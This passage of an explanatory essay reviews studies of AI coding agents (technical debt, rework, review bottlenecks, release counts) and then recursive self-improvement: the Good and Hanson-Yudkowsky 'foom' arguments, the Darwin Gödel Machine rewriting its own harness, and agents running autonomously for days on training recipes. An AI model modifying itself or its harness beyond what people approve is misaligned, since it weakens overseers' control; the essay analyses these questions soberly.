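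These projects, much like Thomas's, had a short burst of extra output and a lasting increase in debt. The debt may have slowed them down. The researchers tested this with a second set of models, which track how output, warnings and complexity affect one another from month to month. Growth in a project's size accounts for most of the growth in both warnings and complexity. Once the models account for size, Cursor has no significant effect on warnings, but it still raises complexity by about 9%. Most of the debt therefore seems to come from having more code, and a smaller part from the code being more convoluted.

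### How much complexity would cancel the gain?

One of these models predicts how many lines a project will add next month from its current complexity and whether it uses Cursor, along with its size and other characteristics. With everything else equal, the relationship is:

lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.718) × e^(1.044 × Cursor)

Cursor is 1 for projects that have adopted it and 0 for the rest. Since e^1.044 is about 2.84, adopters add 2.84 times as many lines as similar projects with the same complexity. Doubling the complexity multiplies output by 2^(−0.718), or 0.61, a fall of 39%. (The paper's text says 64.5%, but that doesn't follow from the coefficient in its table. The text also gives the average rise in complexity as 25% in one place, where the table has 42%.)

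Complexity would cancel the whole gain from Cursor if it cut output by a factor of 2.84, which would happen at about 4.3 times its old level (2.84^(1/0.718)). The measured level was only 1.42 times the old one, which reduces output by about 22%. Adopters would therefore still add about 2.2 times as much code as similar projects without Cursor.

By the same calculation, warnings would have to reach 5.9 times their old level to cancel the gain. The measured rise was 30%, which reduces output by about 14%. Even if we apply both reductions in full, which probably counts some of the same trouble twice, adopters would still add 1.9 times as much code. The actual gain disappeared after two months, so debt alone doesn't explain the loss.

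The threshold depends heavily on the estimate for Cursor, though, and 2.84 is a very large effect. If Cursor raised output only 1.5-fold, the gain would disappear once complexity reached about 1.8 times its old level, which could plausibly happen within a year or two.

The researchers suggest that many people tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated on harder work, and gave it up. A configuration file shows that somebody tried the tool, not that anyone still uses it. Output remained higher in months when developers edited their Cursor files, and so were presumably still using it. This supports the researchers' explanation, but developers are also more likely to edit these files in months when they are working a lot on the project anyway.

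The rise in debt is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers repeated the analysis with a method that estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages the results. This gave 4% less complexity and 10% fewer warnings, but neither change was statistically significant. These estimates are imprecise, but the confidence interval for complexity ends at about +20%, which conflicts with the main estimate of +42%. The researchers prefer the main estimate because many of the monthly groups are small, and they advise caution about the results on quality. If the lower figures are right, debt explains even less of the fade.

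### Who does the rework

A project can maintain its total output while its most experienced developers lose time. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this happened in 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft. When GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, it endorsed only five languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, for a year before and a year after the release.

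Projects in the endorsed languages added 18% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests. Rework, measured as the commits people added to a pull request after first submitting it, rose by 2.4% with the number of pull requests held constant. Combined with the extra pull requests, that makes about 7% more rework in total, which is small next to the 18% increase in code.

But the extra work fell unevenly. Among 1,699 individual contributors, the quarter who were most active before the release reviewed 6.5% more pull requests afterward and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. According to Xu and colleagues, a typical core contributor at Microsoft made 976 commits and 166 reviews a year before the release, so the change was about ten more reviews and 164 fewer commits a year.

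Ten extra reviews seem unlikely to take as long as 164 commits, so reviewing probably isn't the whole reason for the drop. People who were unusually active one year also tend to be less active the next, and the comparison with other languages may not fully correct for this. The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot. They inferred exposure from the programming language, during a preview open only to selected users. At the time, Copilot offered completions, not an agent that could run its own tests, so the 2.4% is a poor guide to rework in 2026. It seems more likely that the burden would still fall on the same people, because someone who knows the project has to judge the code no matter who or what wrote it.

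### How long the flaws last

If developers soon fix the flaws that AI introduces, those flaws have little time to slow later work. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual flaws to see whether this happens. They collected 302,579 commits, each with an explicit mark from one of five AI assistants, such as Claude or Copilot, from 6,299 open-source projects. They ran static analysis on the code just before and just after each commit to see which problems it had introduced or fixed, then checked whether the introduced problems were still in the latest version of the project.

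The commits introduced 484,366 problems, though about nine in ten commits introduced none. Of these problems, 89% were code smells, flaws such as unused variables that make code harder to understand or change without necessarily breaking it. The rest were security risks or errors that could make the program fail. In one project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so that line couldn't run until a maintainer added the definition three weeks later.

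The latest versions still contained 22.7% of the tracked problems. The share varied little with age, at 21% for problems less than three months old and 23% for those more than nine months old. Developers may fix most problems within weeks and then leave the rest, but the figures don't follow one set of problems over time, because the older ones also came from earlier tools and different projects. Liu and colleagues also count a problem as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, even if that person hadn't noticed the problem.

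The same commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they introduced more errors than they fixed, and about three security risks for every two they fixed.

The number of surviving problems had passed 100,000 by February 2026 and was still rising, but so was the number of AI-written commits. If a fixed share of problems survives, the total grows in step with the code, and the number per thousand lines doesn't rise. The researchers couldn't be sure that any unmarked commit was free of AI, so they had no comparison group of commits written without it. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether people working without AI would have left fewer problems.

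### Agents extending their own code

Benchmarks can show what agents do to their own code when no people are involved. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems whose requirements arrive in stages, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches code. The first stage covers only Python, the second adds two more languages, and the fifth adds another three. An agent that writes the details of Python into every part of the tool at the first stage will have to undo this later. At each stage, the agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

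None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is harsh because a mistake at the second stage can cause failures at every later one. On the main functions of each new stage alone, the models' average success rate fell from 65% at the start to 36% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

The researchers also measured what they call erosion, the tendency for complexity to collect in a few large functions (named blocks of code that do one job). They give each function a weight:

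weight = number of paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 200, and five small functions with four paths and 20 lines each weigh about 89 together. A program made of these six functions has an erosion of 200/289, or 69%. The average was 68% for the agents' code and 34% for 473 open-source Python projects.

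Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the open-source projects. In one of the agents' attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 extended a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, adding nearly identical code for each new option and never moving the shared code elsewhere. On average, erosion rose about five times as fast per stage in the agents' code as between sampled commits in a typical open-source project. This comparison is loose because a stage adds a whole feature to a small new program, while many of the commits came from large projects that a single change can hardly alter.

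Breakage also accumulates in other benchmarks. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), agents scored over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when each task built on their earlier work. They could still write new features late in a project, but they failed to keep the old ones working, and eventually faults accumulated faster than they could fix them. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on long sequences of changes and also found that the models had particular trouble preventing regressions.

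These agents worked without anyone reviewing the result between tasks. The recipe owner would notice if the search stopped working and have it repaired before asking for the filter. So the benchmarks are better evidence of the problems people have to prevent when they work with an agent than of how quickly that work slows down.

### The same task on different code

A falling success rate doesn't prove that the code has become harder to work with. As *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out, success on a later task in a sequence depends on both the task's difficulty and the code it starts from. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) sets out a way to separate the two, using two linked tasks from a real project. An agent does the second task twice, once on top of a developer's solution to the first and once on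 top of an agent's. Only the starting code differs between the two attempts, so a difference in success must come from that code.

Researchers can also give the code to people, who have to understand it before they can change it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some wrote code with AI assistants and others without. New participants were then randomly assigned one of these solutions to extend without AI. Those who extended AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the others in how long they took or in the quality of what they wrote.

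This is the most direct test of whether AI-assisted code burdens the next developer, and it found no such burden. But it covers only one handover. Thomas's program became hard to change only after a week of adding features, so an experiment with one handover could miss the problem entirely. The experiment also doesn't include the agents of 2026, which write far more of the code.

### Newer models and human yardsticks

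The data on Copilot end in 2022, and the data on Cursor end in August 2025. Results from Orlanski and colleagues only partly support the reasonable expectation that later models write cleaner code. Average erosion fell from 73% with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% with Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7. The benchmark doesn't cover Fable 5 or anything later. In the open-source projects that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, complexity also rose after teams adopted agents, even in projects with rules files.

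Another objection is that complexity scores measure how hard code is for people to read. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, so perhaps the function's complexity doesn't matter. The Cursor study raises this possibility. In its sample of warnings, those about poorly chosen names rose the most, from 12 to 33 new warnings per project each month, while those about faulty logic rose only from 8 to 10.

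*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested the objection with six pairs of projects, each with one version cleaner than the other. Across 33 tasks, agents were no more likely to finish on the cleaner version, but they used fewer resources. The paper concludes that what makes code easier for people to maintain appears to help agents too. This suggests that complexity scores exaggerate the danger of an agent getting stuck, though six pairs is a small sample. The scores may still be a fair guide to the resources an agent will need, and to how much the owner will understand when she has to step in.

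### Paying for the clean-up

Agents can also reduce debt, as Liu and colleagues' data on code smells show. In SlopCodeBench, a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, below the average for the open-source projects. But with that prompt GPT-5.5 passed every test at only 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%, and each stage cost 11% more. In most cases the code started out better but still deteriorated at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first stage and the last.

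A better prompt therefore seems to delay the need for clean-up, but somebody still has to schedule it. Thomas did so after his second week, and Akita stopped work on his text editor six times to clean up. If AI makes the recipe owner 1.5 times as fast, spending a third of her time on clean-up would bring her back to the speed she had without it.

Suppose her project is the slowing one from the earlier table, which starts at 1.5 and loses 3% a day. She could add features for four days and use the fifth to restore the code to its original state. Over 40 days, she would finish about 46 days' worth of features, compared with 35 if she never cleaned up. Her gain over working without AI would shrink from 50% to about 15%, but it would last. After 20 days, however, both approaches would have produced about 23 days' worth of features, so cleaning up would not have increased her output over the first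 month of work.

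## Does more code become more finished software?

Even in a tidy project, writing the code is only part of getting a feature to visitors. Before the filter goes live, the recipe owner has to review it, try it on a phone and decide whether it should include drafts for paying members. If the agent writes three features in the time she needs to review one, two of them wait. Three studies from 2026 examined how much of the extra code became finished software.

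### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers by combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. They compared autocomplete with two later generations of tools. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as the cloud version of Codex, work alone and submit a pull request.

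The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included many people who used AI privately. The table shows how much weekly output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a packaged, numbered version of the software.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
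|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up the three effects. Someone who uses all three generations would make about 180% more commits than without AI, but would work on only 50% more projects and publish 30% more releases.

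These figures average each developer's own percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 50 to 100. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. The people who write most of the code therefore had smaller percentage gains than the average. The release figures cover only developers who had published at least one release in the 11 weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample. Among them, Claude Code adopters published 29% more releases, while Codex adopters showed no measurable change.

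Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look useful even if it had no effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found 23% more commits among its adopters. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so 23% is a rough upper limit on this bias. It is far below the 109% increase for interactive agents.

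### Completed tasks at 718 firms

Public GitHub projects leave out most commercial software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses private data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The paper compares firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

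After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These figures are much lower than those from GitHub, probably because they include engineers who rarely used the agents. Assistants that only suggest code had smaller effects, and the 9% rise in commits was the only statistically significant one.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and whole features that teams marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. Teams resolve a task once its code is in use. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%, but agents may still have produced a smaller one. The tasks don't seem to have grown either, since a machine learning model's estimates of how long each would take an engineer stayed about the same.

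Unchanged output could also mean that firms were finishing the same work with fewer engineers. The study found no significant change in engineering jobs, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

The extra code seems to have piled up at review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that, in the study, the time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, even though the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. Reviewers also left 35% more comments per pull request. This is more direct evidence of a bottleneck than the shrinking percentages on GitHub, because releases can lag behind code for other reasons. A team that publishes a new version on the first of every month will make 12 releases a year however fast it writes code.

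### Doubling pull requests at one company

He and colleagues followed a software company whose chief technology officer publicly asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within 12 months. Among the 564 of 802 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests opened per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

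Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but it rose as individual developers adopted AI and roughly doubled within nine months of adoption. Adoption raised pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He et al. estimate that pull requests for new features roughly doubled and those for bug fixes rose 2.6-fold. They had no access to the company's task tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones AI had introduced.

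They also couldn't count finished features or releases. In the GitHub study, pull requests rose 2.5-fold while releases rose 1.3-fold, so pull requests could double while finished software increases much less.

He and colleagues associate most of their company's gain with accumulated use, which would fit a gain that compounds. But Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release saw their gain in commits shrink and then level off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. The gain rose sharply only after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early adopters of autocomplete in 2022 had the same underlying model throughout and showed no growth after an initial burst.

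If practice, notes or tests had been the main source of growth, these developers should have kept speeding up while the model stayed the same. The timing suggests that better models caused more of the later growth than anything the developers had accumulated, though it isn't proof, because Anthropic may also have improved Claude Code itself in November.

### Why extra code reaches a ceiling

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. In their model, software passes through a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human work such as reviewing, coordinating and deciding. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is high, plenty of code can make up for scarce review, but at zero, extra code is useless without more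 review, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is fairly close to zero.

If the human work at a stage stays fixed, the formula for its output is:

output multiple = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is how many times more AI-assisted work arrives, w is the weight of that work, and σ is the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and AI-assisted work rises 2.8-fold, as commits did:

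(0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

A 2.8-fold increase in AI-assisted work raises output by only 24%. With unlimited AI-assisted work, the first term disappears and output rises by 26%, since 0.5^(−1/3) is about 1.26. Any increase beyond 2.8-fold could therefore add only about two percentage points.

The equal weights are only an illustration. The study's own estimate gives the output of the previous stage a weight of 0.75, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to 59%. But code has to pass through five such stages before release. If we start with autocomplete's 228% more lines and apply the formula five times, we get:

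| Output | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Projects worked on | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

Starting with unlimited lines instead would also raise releases by only about 9%.

The close fit isn't an independent test of the model, which the researchers call "highly stylized", because they chose the weight and the elasticity to match these same five measurements. The elasticity estimate also depends on the steep drop from lines to files. If some of the extra lines were padding, the true elasticity could be higher, which would raise the ceiling sharply. With equal weights, the ceiling is 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, 100% at 0.5 and 700% at 0.75.

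The model may also underestimate the gains because it doesn't account for people moving their time from one stage to another. Suppose the recipe owner used to spend six hours writing each feature and two hours reviewing it. If the agent did all the writing, she could spend her eight-hour day on review and finish four features instead of one. The 26% ceiling wouldn't apply to her. But the GitHub developers presumably could move their time too, and their releases still rose by only about 30%. Some of the time they saved may have gone into reviewing longer code, or into projects they hadn't yet released.

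### What the ceiling means for compounding

The table uses the formula with equal weights to show how much finished software would result if AI-assisted drafting doubled in speed every month. That is a far stronger compounding gain than any study has found.

| Month | Drafting speed | Output if human work stays the same | Output if human work gets 10% faster every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
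| 1 | 2 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.26 | 1.67 |

If human work doesn't speed up, drafting gains compound but output gains don't, and after the first month the owner would see little more than a constant gain. If human work also speeds up, output keeps growing, but its growth soon settles at about 10% a month, the rate of the slower-growing input.

Small improvements in review can increase output more than large ones in drafting. Once drafting is 2.8 times as fast, doubling its speed again adds about 1% to output, while making the human work 10% faster adds about 9%. For gains to compound in finished software, this week's work has to make next week's reviewing, testing and deciding faster too. Reliable tests do this by reducing how much the owner has to check by hand. A note that only helps the agent write the filter sooner does much less, and technical debt slows her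 reviews.

The limit also changes as tools improve. If interactive agents only wrote more lines, the model would predict about 32% more commits and 9% more releases. The measured gains were 109% and 20%, which suggests that these agents also help at later stages, for instance by summarising changes for the reviewer. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of these stages.

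### Can AI take over the review?

Developers at a company studied by He and colleagues produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on AI review bots, which read a pull request and comment on possible faults. Near the end of the study, it also began to approve some pull requests automatically.

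| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human review also became more superficial. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author.

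In 2025, the threshold for the slowest tenth of pull requests rose to 66 hours from first commit to merge, then fell in early 2026. But among pull requests with written human comments, the threshold was still 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume. The overall figure fell because the company sent fewer pull requests through careful human review, which had not become any faster.

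Quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature. The extra bug fixes seem to reflect more activity overall rather than more faults.

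These are weak measures of quality, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They miss outages, security holes and code that will be hard to change next year. A duplicated rule like the one for the recipe owner's drafts could pass an automated review and cause no trouble until somebody changed only one copy. The study also can't show how many faults the bots catch compared with people, because nobody randomly assigned pull requests to one kind of review or the other. A company could test this by assigning them randomly and counting the faults that surface over the following months.

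Automated review would increase how much software gets finished if it could safely replace human work, but it can't replace all of it. A bot can detect that the filter code contradicts the search code, but it can't account for the owner's decision to show drafts to paying members unless she has written that down.

### What the counts leave out

Counting releases misses a lot of useful software. Each merged change to the recipe site goes live without a version number, so even major improvements would add nothing to the count. Bun's whole translation into Rust would count as one release. People also use agents to build small personal tools that they never publish.

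Chen and Stratton's data partly address this objection, because they cover private company work and count completed tasks. If firms were getting far more done without publishing it, completed tasks should have risen by more than 12%. Neither study captures untracked personal tools or improvements in quality. A team that finishes the same number of tasks but does each one better would appear to have gained nothing.

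Demirer and colleagues searched app stores for signs of value. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But each month's new iPhone apps together collected about as many ratings in their first three months as before, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

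The researchers conclude that most of the additional apps aren't reaching users in meaningful numbers. But the number of apps with an audience can rise even as their share falls. If 40,000 apps appeared in one month and 21% reached ten ratings, 8,400 apps would have reached that mark. If 80,000 appeared a year later and 14% did, the number would be 11,200. The flat total would then mean more apps were sharing the same amount of attention. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. The data are consistent with either explanation.

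Finally, firms may still be adapting to AI. He et al. compare it to the computers that companies bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. The comparison is reasonable, since their company needed ten months to reach its target and rebuilt its review process along the way. Releases in the GitHub study were also still rising gradually months after adoption. If slow reorganisation is the main obstacle, completed tasks should start to rise first at the firms that have used agents longest. If they don't, the bottleneck is probably in the work itself, and firms will need better ways to review and test code before faster drafting can help them much.

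## How does this differ from an AI system improving itself?

Working with an agent improves only the recipe owner's site, her files and what she knows. The model stays the same unless its maker replaces it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then build even better ones, with little or no human work. Both processes involve AI-written code, but they differ in what that code changes.

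### Five things a round can improve

A round of work with an agent can improve:

1. an ordinary program, such as a website;
2. a project's notes and tests, which make later work on that project easier;
3. the agent's own harness, such as its tools for editing files;
4. the methods and code that people use to train models;
5. the weights of a successor model.

Improvements further down the list can affect more future work. A better search box helps one site's visitors, while a better editing tool for a coding agent helps on every project where people use that agent. A better training method can make a new model more capable at almost everything, but only after someone pays to train it.

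A case is closer to an AI system improving itself if the improvement helps with unrelated tasks, if whatever was improved carries out the next round of improvement, and if that round could run without the person.

| Case | Helps with an unrelated task? | Does the next round? | Could run without the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web shop built in a week | Hardly | No | Partly |
| A rules file | A little | No, but the agent reads it | Yes, probably with worse notes |
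| An agent that edits its own harness | Yes, on other coding tasks | Yes | Yes, for about two weeks so far |
| An agent that improves a training recipe | Yes, if the recipe works on larger models | Only if a model trained with it takes over the research | Yes, for several days so far |

Suppose the recipe owner spends a week adding a shop that sells cookbooks. She could reuse its payment code in another shop, but the code wouldn't help an agent translate Bun into Rust, and the shop itself doesn't build software. With a good enough specification, an agent might write most of the shop overnight. That would be automation, but the agent would be no better at programming afterward.

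Her rules file affects the next round, but the model stays the same. A line about unpublished recipes is useless outside her site, while a general preference for short functions might carry over to her other projects.

When an agent rewrites its own editing tool, it uses the new version to make the next change, so one improvement can help produce another. An agent that improves a training recipe usually doesn't benefit from its own work. Someone has to train a new model with the recipe and have that model work on the next recipe before the first improvement can contribute to a second.

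AI models can help improve their successors even when humans direct the work. For example, a laboratory's staff might choose every experiment and approve every change while its current model writes the code that trains a better one.

### Good's machine and Engelbart's tools

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good described a case in which the answer to all three questions is yes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the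 twentieth century.

Good's argument starts with a machine that no longer needs people, so it doesn't cover the period before that. It also leaves open how quickly one machine follows another. If each new design took twice as much work as the last, but each machine worked only 1.5 times as fast as the one before, each step would take a third longer than the previous one, and the machines would keep improving but more and more slowly.

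Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, started from people and their tools instead. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), he proposed a programme for using computers to make people better at solving complex problems. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), he counted both faster and better understanding as gains. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he saw people's skills and tools as developing together and called his strategy bootstrapping. His team would build tools that helped it build better tools, much as the recipe owner hopes this week's tests will help with next week's features.

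In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Many of its inventions later spread around the world, but they never made the team radically more productive.

### Why the tools didn't run away

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the reasons in blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI system improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

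Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools that improve one another and keeps the best versions to itself until it can outcompete most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart's team had good ideas decades early, but Hanson argued that a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He questioned why we should expect a small group of AI minds to pull far ahead of the rest of the world when a team with such a head start couldn't.

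Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's tools could not have led to runaway improvement, but for other reasons. In his post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compared them to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster. Such a compiler may become 50% faster by optimising its own code, but repeating the process gives no further speedup, because the faster compiler is no better at finding improvements.

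He also argued that Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of mental work. A word processor makes it easier to move a paragraph but not to think of a good argument. If struggling with the typewriter takes up only a tenth as much of the work as the inventor believes, an expected 20% gain becomes 2%. Engelbart's team also depended on progress elsewhere, such as better chips. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by half a percent.

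These effects can be combined into one number, k, which Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear reactors. It is the amount of further improvement that each improvement produces. If k stays constant, a simple version of the sum is:

total gain = first gain × (1 + k + k² + …)

If the first gain is 50% and k is 0.2, later gains are 10%, 2% and so on, and the total approaches 62.5%. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky thought even a team using computers to make computers would have a k below 1.

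Eliezer Yudkowsky expected an AI system to be different because it could take over more and more of the work that Douglas Engelbart's team had left to outsiders or done in their own heads. Robin Hanson saw no reason why AI systems would build on their own successes better than human teams with tools do. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the work one system or organisation could do itself.

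A few days later, Yudkowsky made a stronger prediction, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argued that if a process that is good at improving other processes works on itself, it should either stall or accelerate out of control, and that progress at an ordinary human pace is very unlikely. AI-assisted programming doesn't test this prediction well, because people still do part of every round.

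One commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that Engelbart had largely succeeded, since engineers need existing computers to design new chips. Yudkowsky had allowed for this kind of feedback in his post, but he thought it spread slowly through the whole economy and gave no single team a lead.

Both men's reasons apply to the owner of the recipe site, who still has to decide what it should do and contributes almost nothing to the next AI model.

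### An agent that rewrites its own harness

A Gödel machine is a theoretical system that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. In practice, such proofs are impossible to find for most changes to an AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used tests instead. It started with one coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.

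In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few descendants. The agent read logs of its earlier test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. This kept the search from getting stuck on one promising but limited design.

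The best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. The original agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change let the agent edit selected lines instead of replacing a whole file. Another had it make several attempts and use a model to pick the best.

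Choosing the best of so many agents by their scores rewards luck as well as ability. The winner scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full set. The 50% on SWE-bench may be too high for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better agents were also better at improving agents by running a version in which the original agent made every change, so earlier gains couldn't help with later ones. This version's results rose at first but soon levelled off below those of the self-editing version. The comparison tests for feedback more directly than any of the studies of human-in-the-loop projects, but it covers only one kind of harness over 80 rounds and doesn't show that the improvement was accelerating.

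They also put other models into the original and improved harnesses:

| Model | SWE-bench score with the original harness | SWE-bench score with the improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The gains carried over, though much less to OpenAI's o3-mini than to the newer Claude model. Switching to the newer Claude made almost no difference in the original harness but added 9.5 points in the improved one, so a better harness can evidently affect how much a better model helps. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

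These results are all for coding tasks, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. People chose the benchmark and built the search. The models' weights and the procedure for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed throughout. Zhang and colleagues expect the underlying model to limit how far the agent can improve, and suggest letting a future version rewrite its own training code.

Other systems make more of the process editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also change the procedure that produces their modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which considers how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This addresses a weakness in the earlier design, which assumed that an agent good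 at solving coding problems would also be good at improving itself.

### Eighteen models and one training recipe

In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes an experiment in which 18 models worked alone as agents on training methods. They worked on the optimiser track of the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights at each step of training.

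The agents started with a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600, a recent claim that the contest had not yet accepted. Each agent had a computer with eight powerful graphics chips and no internet access, and was told never to stop or ask for input. To claim a record, an agent had to train with its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points. The average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce only about once in a thousand tries.

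The table shows some of the best of Prime Intellect's 153 runs, from the full results in its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The gap is the difference between the starting recipe and the human record.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
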